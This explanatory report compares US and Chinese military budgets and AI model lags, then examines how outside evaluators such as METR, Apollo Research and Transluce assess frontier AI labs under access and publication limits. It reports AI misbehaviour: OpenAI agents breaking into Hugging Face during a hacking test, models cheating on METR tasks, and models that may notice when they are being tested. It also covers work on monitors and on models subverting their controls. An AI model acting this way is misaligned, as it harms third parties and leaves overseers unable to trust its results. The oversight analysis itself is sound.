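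Deal responded to the complaint about price conversion by saying that the study had estimated what the United States would have to pay for systems comparable to China's, according to the Hindustan Times' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year*. This is a sensible estimate for a planner who wants to know how many weapons the other side is getting. But the CIA produced its dollar estimates of Soviet forces the same way, so the study has the same index-number problem. Readers also can't tell from a headline that China "spends more" whose prices the analyst used.

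Deal's contracts are not evidence against her figure, nor is Fravel's concern about overreaction evidence for his. All these analysts chose their own methods, and readers can use the published ones to redo the calculations with different assumptions. They can't do this with the intelligence agencies' $700 billion estimate, although it has probably impressed more politicians than any of the others.

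### What the budget figures are used to argue

Eaglen concludes that the United States should quickly enlarge its forces in Asia. While urging Congress to approve $1.5 trillion for the military, President Donald Trump wrote that China was spending "over 4 Trillion Dollars, including Subsidies". SIPRI's estimate of $336 billion is 1.7% of China's economic output, so $4 trillion would be about a fifth. That is a larger share than the CIA estimated the Soviet Union spent on its military at any time after 1960.

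On the other side, Fravel and colleagues warn that exaggerated estimates could push Washington into buying the wrong weapons or neglecting Europe. The belief that China has already caught up might also lead Americans to give up on defending Asia and Chinese hardliners to take more risks. In *Costs of Militarized Rivalry with China*, Kavanagh (2026) writes that treating China as the "pacing threat", the challenge that guides the Pentagon's strategy and spending, has brought significant costs. Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint, calls threat inflation a major problem in judging China's forces.

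Agreeing on the total would settle less of this argument than either side's use of it suggests. Eaglen herself says that equal spending would not produce equal results, because China can concentrate on its own region while America keeps forces around the world. Her critics agree that China can cause serious trouble without catching up. A government could accept the $471 billion estimate and still decide to spend more in the Pacific.

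Congress has also tried to set the rules for the comparison. A bill drafted in June 2023 called for new official estimates of Chinese spending. According to Fravel and colleagues, the draft would have counted civilian projects with military uses for China but not for the United States, and excluded American veterans' benefits other than pensions. Even a balanced panel would have reported a smaller gap between American and Chinese spending under those rules. A later defence act required the Pentagon to carry out and publish a comparison.

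### How far behind are Chinese AI models?

Budgets are an even poorer guide to AI capabilities. CBS News cites a Stanford University estimate that Chinese government funds invested about $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, and a 2020 study that put the Chinese military's AI spending at more than $1.6 billion a year. Neither figure measures what the resulting systems can do, so researchers give Chinese and American models the same tests and report how long the Chinese models took to match scores that American ones had already achieved.

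Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the leading models since January 2026. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, but the estimate doesn't measure the gap between China and the United States, because American companies also release open models and a Chinese company can keep its best model closed. If an American company released the strongest open model, Epoch's figure could shrink without any change in what Chinese companies can build.

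The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for two models. It tested them only on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and warned against drawing wider conclusions. The top of its range is nearly twice Epoch's figure, but both estimates can be right because they cover different models and skills.

Anyone who wants a single number for the gap has to decide how much each skill counts. Suppose a rival's models are 3 months behind in mathematics and 7 months behind in cyber tasks. If mathematics counts for 80% and cyber for 20%, the overall lag is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.8 months. With the weights reversed, it is 6.2 months. Mathematicians and security specialists could each choose the weights that seemed natural to them and publish different gaps from the same test results. A bank worried about hackers should use the 7-month cyber lag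 instead of either average.

Even on one test, a difference of a point or two can greatly change the estimated lag. If the best American model scored 60 in January and its successor scored 70 in July, a Chinese model that scored 70 in September would be two months behind. If it scored 69 instead, a researcher who looked for the latest American model it had matched would go back to January and report a lag of eight months. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a more reasonable 2.6 months, but this assumes that progress was steady between releases.

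The lag in months also depends on the pace of progress. If the best American score rises by 15 points a year, a Chinese model 5 points behind is four months behind. If it rises by 30 points a year, the same model is two months behind. The lag halves even though the Chinese model is no closer in score, and the gap in score could matter more to someone deciding which model to use.

### DeepSeek and the lead of two or three years

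In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had chaired a national commission on AI, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China. This was a reasonable estimate because American companies had produced the best-known models and the US government had restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. By late 2024 Schmidt had changed his mind and said China had caught up remarkably fast. Chinese laboratories had been publishing their methods and releasing models all year, so outsiders could check such claims themselves.

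On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first prominent American model of this kind, o1, as a preview in September 2024 and released the full version in December. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on difficult competition mathematics problems, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, against 75.7% for o1. These were DeepSeek's own tests, but outsiders could download R1 and repeat them.

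R1 had therefore matched o1 in mathematics within weeks of o1's full release, and about four months after its preview. If the lead had been two or three years, a Chinese model this capable should not have appeared until 2026 at the earliest. R1 alone is enough to refute a claim that broad. But OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, in December 2024, though it was not yet publicly available, so R1 does not show that the two countries were level. It also does not show that China had caught up in making chips, where a lead of years was much easier to defend.

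People on both sides of the debate over chip exports used R1 as evidence. Within days of its release, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that it made export controls more important, because access to chips would decide whether China could keep up as models became more expensive to train. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the controls a failure that had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Nvidia wants to sell to China. *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025), published later by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, used the Pentagon's report on Chinese forces to argue for tighter controls on components for making AI chips.

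A small gap fits either argument. If Chinese models are four months behind with the controls in place, the controls may have caused the whole delay, or the models might have been four months behind anyway. Measuring the gap more precisely would not settle this, because the answer depends on how large the gap would have been if America had kept selling the chips. Some chips have also got through despite the controls. Huang told senators he believed that computers containing Nvidia's chips had been smuggled, so today's gap is at best a test of the controls as officials have enforced them.

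## Who assesses AI systems now

AI companies do most of the testing of their own models, and they usually decide which outsiders may see a model before its release. Some of these outsiders are experts whom a company invites to attack a model for a few weeks and report its faults. Others work for small organisations, mostly nonprofits, that test models full time. The British and American governments also have testers, at the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Companies neither choose nor pay these officials, who have nonetheless generally tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements that a developer could refuse to sign. Governments also decide what their testers look for, and in 2025 both governments gave their institutes new priorities and removed "safety" from their names.

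Until recently, outside testers usually received the finished model shortly before the public did. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late to start testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The behaviour arose long before there was a finished model to test. Apollo adds that much of the risk depends on a company's own precautions, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and that a model may notice it is being tested. Apollo wants the access it recommends and would get work from it, but its point about timing still holds.

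METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning text the models produce before they answer. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, with an appendix explaining how the two differed. Readers could therefore see what METR had thought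 before Anthropic responded, which they could not do with Team B's single agreed text.

### When the scoring rule moves the result

Even an assessor who sees everything has to decide what counts as success. METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

An invented example shows why the way cheating is counted can matter so much. A model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours. It solves 40 without cheating, fails 40 and cheats on the other 20, perhaps by finding the answers. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the assessor leaves those attempts out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. On METR's curve, with a steepness *k* of 0.5, these rates imply 50% horizons of about 9, 20 and 45 hours. The longest horizon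 is about five times the shortest because the curve is shallow, so a small difference in success rate corresponds to a large difference in task length.

Someone deciding what work to give the model should probably count cheating as failure, since they want the work done. But this can understate the model's capabilities, because it may have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. METR published all three figures, which was more honest than choosing one. It had warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and two of the three figures are above that limit.

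The software around a model can affect its result as much as the scoring method does. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, ran GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in two set-ups and published both results on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in the set-up the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's features for managing what information the model has available as it works.

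The lower score is fairer for ranking Astra against its rivals, which did not have OpenAI's features. The higher score is more informative about what Astra can do with such features, and a safety assessor who looked only at the lower score would have underestimated it. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the benchmark. ARC Prize treated 62.7% as the like-for-like figure and declined to call Astra AGI.

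In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and disclosed that it had used its own models to make these ratings. A model may share the blind spots of the system it is rating, or give it too much credit. If the bias stayed the same all year, the percentages would be wrong but the growth would still be real. If Anthropic had changed the rating model between February and August, that change could account for some of the growth. Asking people to rate a random sample of the same work, without seeing the model's ratings, would show how large the bias was.

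In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished studies and asked the researchers who wrote those studies to judge the results. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both attempts. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

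The authors knew those questions better than anyone, and the agents could not have copied the answers because the studies were unpublished. But researchers who have spent months on one approach may be hard to persuade that another is sound. They could have judged the agents' work alongside attempts by other people, without knowing which was which. The sample is also tiny. Agents that could satisfy such authors 60% of the time would still fail twice in a row 16% of the time. The rejections don't contradict Anthropic's 26%, since a model can lead a good deal of supervised work without producing a study that an expert would accept.

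### What 153 novices could show

Experts on biological weapons have had to judge an AI capability that nobody can safely test in full. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but a model already had when the institute published their forecasts.

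A written test measures a model's knowledge, but an attacker would also have to do the physical laboratory work. In mid-2025, researchers ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling those needed to produce a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group.

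Those numbers can't support a conclusion either way. A rough 95% interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a drop of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6, so the result is consistent with AI nearly doubling the rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

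A later analysis combined the individual tasks, which more people completed, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have made success less likely. Small effects on single tasks can compound over a sequence. If a novice has a 20% chance of completing each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three is 0.8%. Multiplying each step's chance by 1.4 raises that to 2.2%, multiplying by 2.62 raises it to 14%, and multiplying by 0.74 lowers it to 0.3%.

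A panel could quote the trial accurately to support either scepticism (5.2% against 6.6%) or alarm (the factor of 1.4). People who were confident of a very large effect on novices in 2025 should have revised their view after the trial, but hardly anyone else should have. It tested mid-2025 models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the much stronger models of 2026. It also didn't test people with some training, who may be better able to use good advice.

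### The embedded evaluators

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR and one from another nonprofit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in all. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the criticism of the agents comes from the investigators themselves.)

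On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside assessors work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published principles for such assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. Under one principle, assessors should give a company time to fix problems before they publish their findings. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it also lets the company announce the fix at the same time as the problem.

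The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation based on unnamed sources, reported that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings without such control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic said the account did not fairly describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. One proposal to protect trade secrets was to have company staff watch the evaluators as they worked.

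Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR would get employee-like access and publish its results. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

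Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. A company can reasonably want to know an evaluator before sharing secrets with it, but an evaluator that hopes Anthropic will move it to a higher tier has a reason to be gentle in its first report.

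OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, and can set its own priorities within that run. It will also test the monitors meant to catch such behaviour.

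| Assessor | Company | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve the review |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one training run, and the monitors | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
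| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their controls | Redactions, and a rule on what employees say |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The company chose the assessor in every row of the table. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and may consider security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are proper grounds, but outsiders can't check whether a company has used them to keep out a difficult critic. A company could publish how many people it rejected, and on which grounds, without revealing secrets.

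Transluce also writes that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

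### Talking to the staff

Employees know which tests their colleagues distrust and which problems were never included in a report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

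Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company hold back an awkward fact that only its staff can confirm. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how the refusal limited its conclusions, so a reader would know that something was missing but not whether it was serious.

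Employees may hesitate to talk even if the rules allow it. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak and a colleague, Mikita Balesni, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this, and no public evidence shows who is right. Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, assessors will learn less from interviewing them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

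### Who pays

In the experiment on forensic experts, a fee from one side was enough to shift people's scores. Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace.

Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will also evaluate Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, so it may meet a narrow reading of the criteria and still have something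 to lose from a harsh report.

Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work looks like contracting for OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience. That may be the most useful work Goodfire could do, since people training a model can act on a warning immediately, but it gives the public less reason to feel reassured.

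Charitable funding avoids some of these problems, but donors also have views, as the funder of the standing panel of AI forecasters did. Evaluators might lean towards alarm if their funders are worried about advanced AI, or towards reassurance if their funders are developers. A levy on all developers, distributed by a public body, would at least stop a company from choosing who received its money.

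### Evidence that readers cannot see

The first results of Anthropic's arrangement appeared on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help rival developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

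Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because competitors would like to know how a company speeds up its research. For the same reason, the problem will recur whenever anyone assesses this subject. Redactions had barely mattered in METR's pilot earlier in the year. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but they have to withhold more of it.

METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about what it showed overall. Another team might therefore have interpreted it differently. As with Team B, readers have to judge the conclusion partly by who reached it. Anthropic could give a second evaluator the same access and have both record their conclusions before comparing them. If they agreed, readers would have better reason to trust a conclusion whose evidence they can't see,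 particularly if the second team started with different expectations.

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has a stricter limit. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish results only for released models. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the internal model has a serious fault, and that Transluce would find such a fault 70% of the time. If Transluce could publish its findings, a report of no serious fault would lower the reader's estimate to 7%. Under the agreement, Transluce cannot publish either result, so the estimate stays at 20%.

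The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company and can act on them. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. After the pilot, a later evaluator will be able to compare those refusals with the ones it receives and ask for the same access Transluce had.

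### Auditors under the accord and the law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to have an internal team check its safety controls and an external auditor or evaluator assess whether those controls work. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which is responsible for making sure the company fixes any problems.

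The accord leaves the choice of auditor to the company. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a method of testing, and the companies will meet to agree on standards. Sending the reports to a board committee could still be useful, because managers can easily ignore an auditor who reports only to them. But if two auditors disagreed, or an auditor disagreed with the internal team, the directors might be the only people who knew.

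OpenAI counts its four assessments towards its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord doesn't define how much an auditor must see, so either a six-week visit or a permanent team could satisfy it.

California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The law does not specify who must do the assessment, so a developer that used no third-party evaluators could comply by saying so.

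The state now also assesses AI systems in a more hostile way, through litigation. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are one side's allegations, and a prosecutor has a strong incentive to count generously. But the company can contest them in court, and the court can order it to hand over documents that an invited evaluator would have to request.

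### Standing panels

Governments have also set up panels whose members are not chosen by AI companies. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after a 2023 summit, summarises the research on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads its more than one hundred contributors, and governments and international bodies nominate the members of its advisory panel. Bengio has warned publicly that AI could threaten human survival, so he was not a neutral choice, but neither would a chair who had dismissed the danger have been. The report cites published work throughout, so readers can check its summaries and see where the evidence conflicts.

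The United Nations has a separate scientific panel of forty members. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. This rule does not require a balance of opinions about AI, but it may help to produce one, since AI researchers' forecasts varied with where they had studied. The panel summarises evidence and does not test models, so it depends on what developers and their evaluators choose to publish.

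The European Union's panel has a stronger position than evaluators working at OpenAI or Anthropic, who can only report it when the company refuses a request. The European Commission selects up to sixty experts, who must be independent of AI providers. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, they can send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can then demand information from the developer and evaluate the model itself, using outside experts if it wishes. But the panel needs some reason for suspicion before it can send an alert, and the first signs of trouble often appear inside the company.

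OpenAI and Microsoft planned a panel with a much narrower task. In October 2025 they agreed that independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved AGI. Large sums depended on the verdict, because OpenAI was to share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed the claim. The companies' announcement did not explain who would choose the experts, what test they would apply or whether they would publish a split vote. In April 2026 the companies revised their agreement so that the payments no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress, which left much less money riding on the panel's decision. ARC Prize avoided choosing between scores of 62.7% and 99.9% by publishing both. The experts would still have had to make such a choice, since a definition of AGI based on such a benchmark could be met at one score and not at the other.
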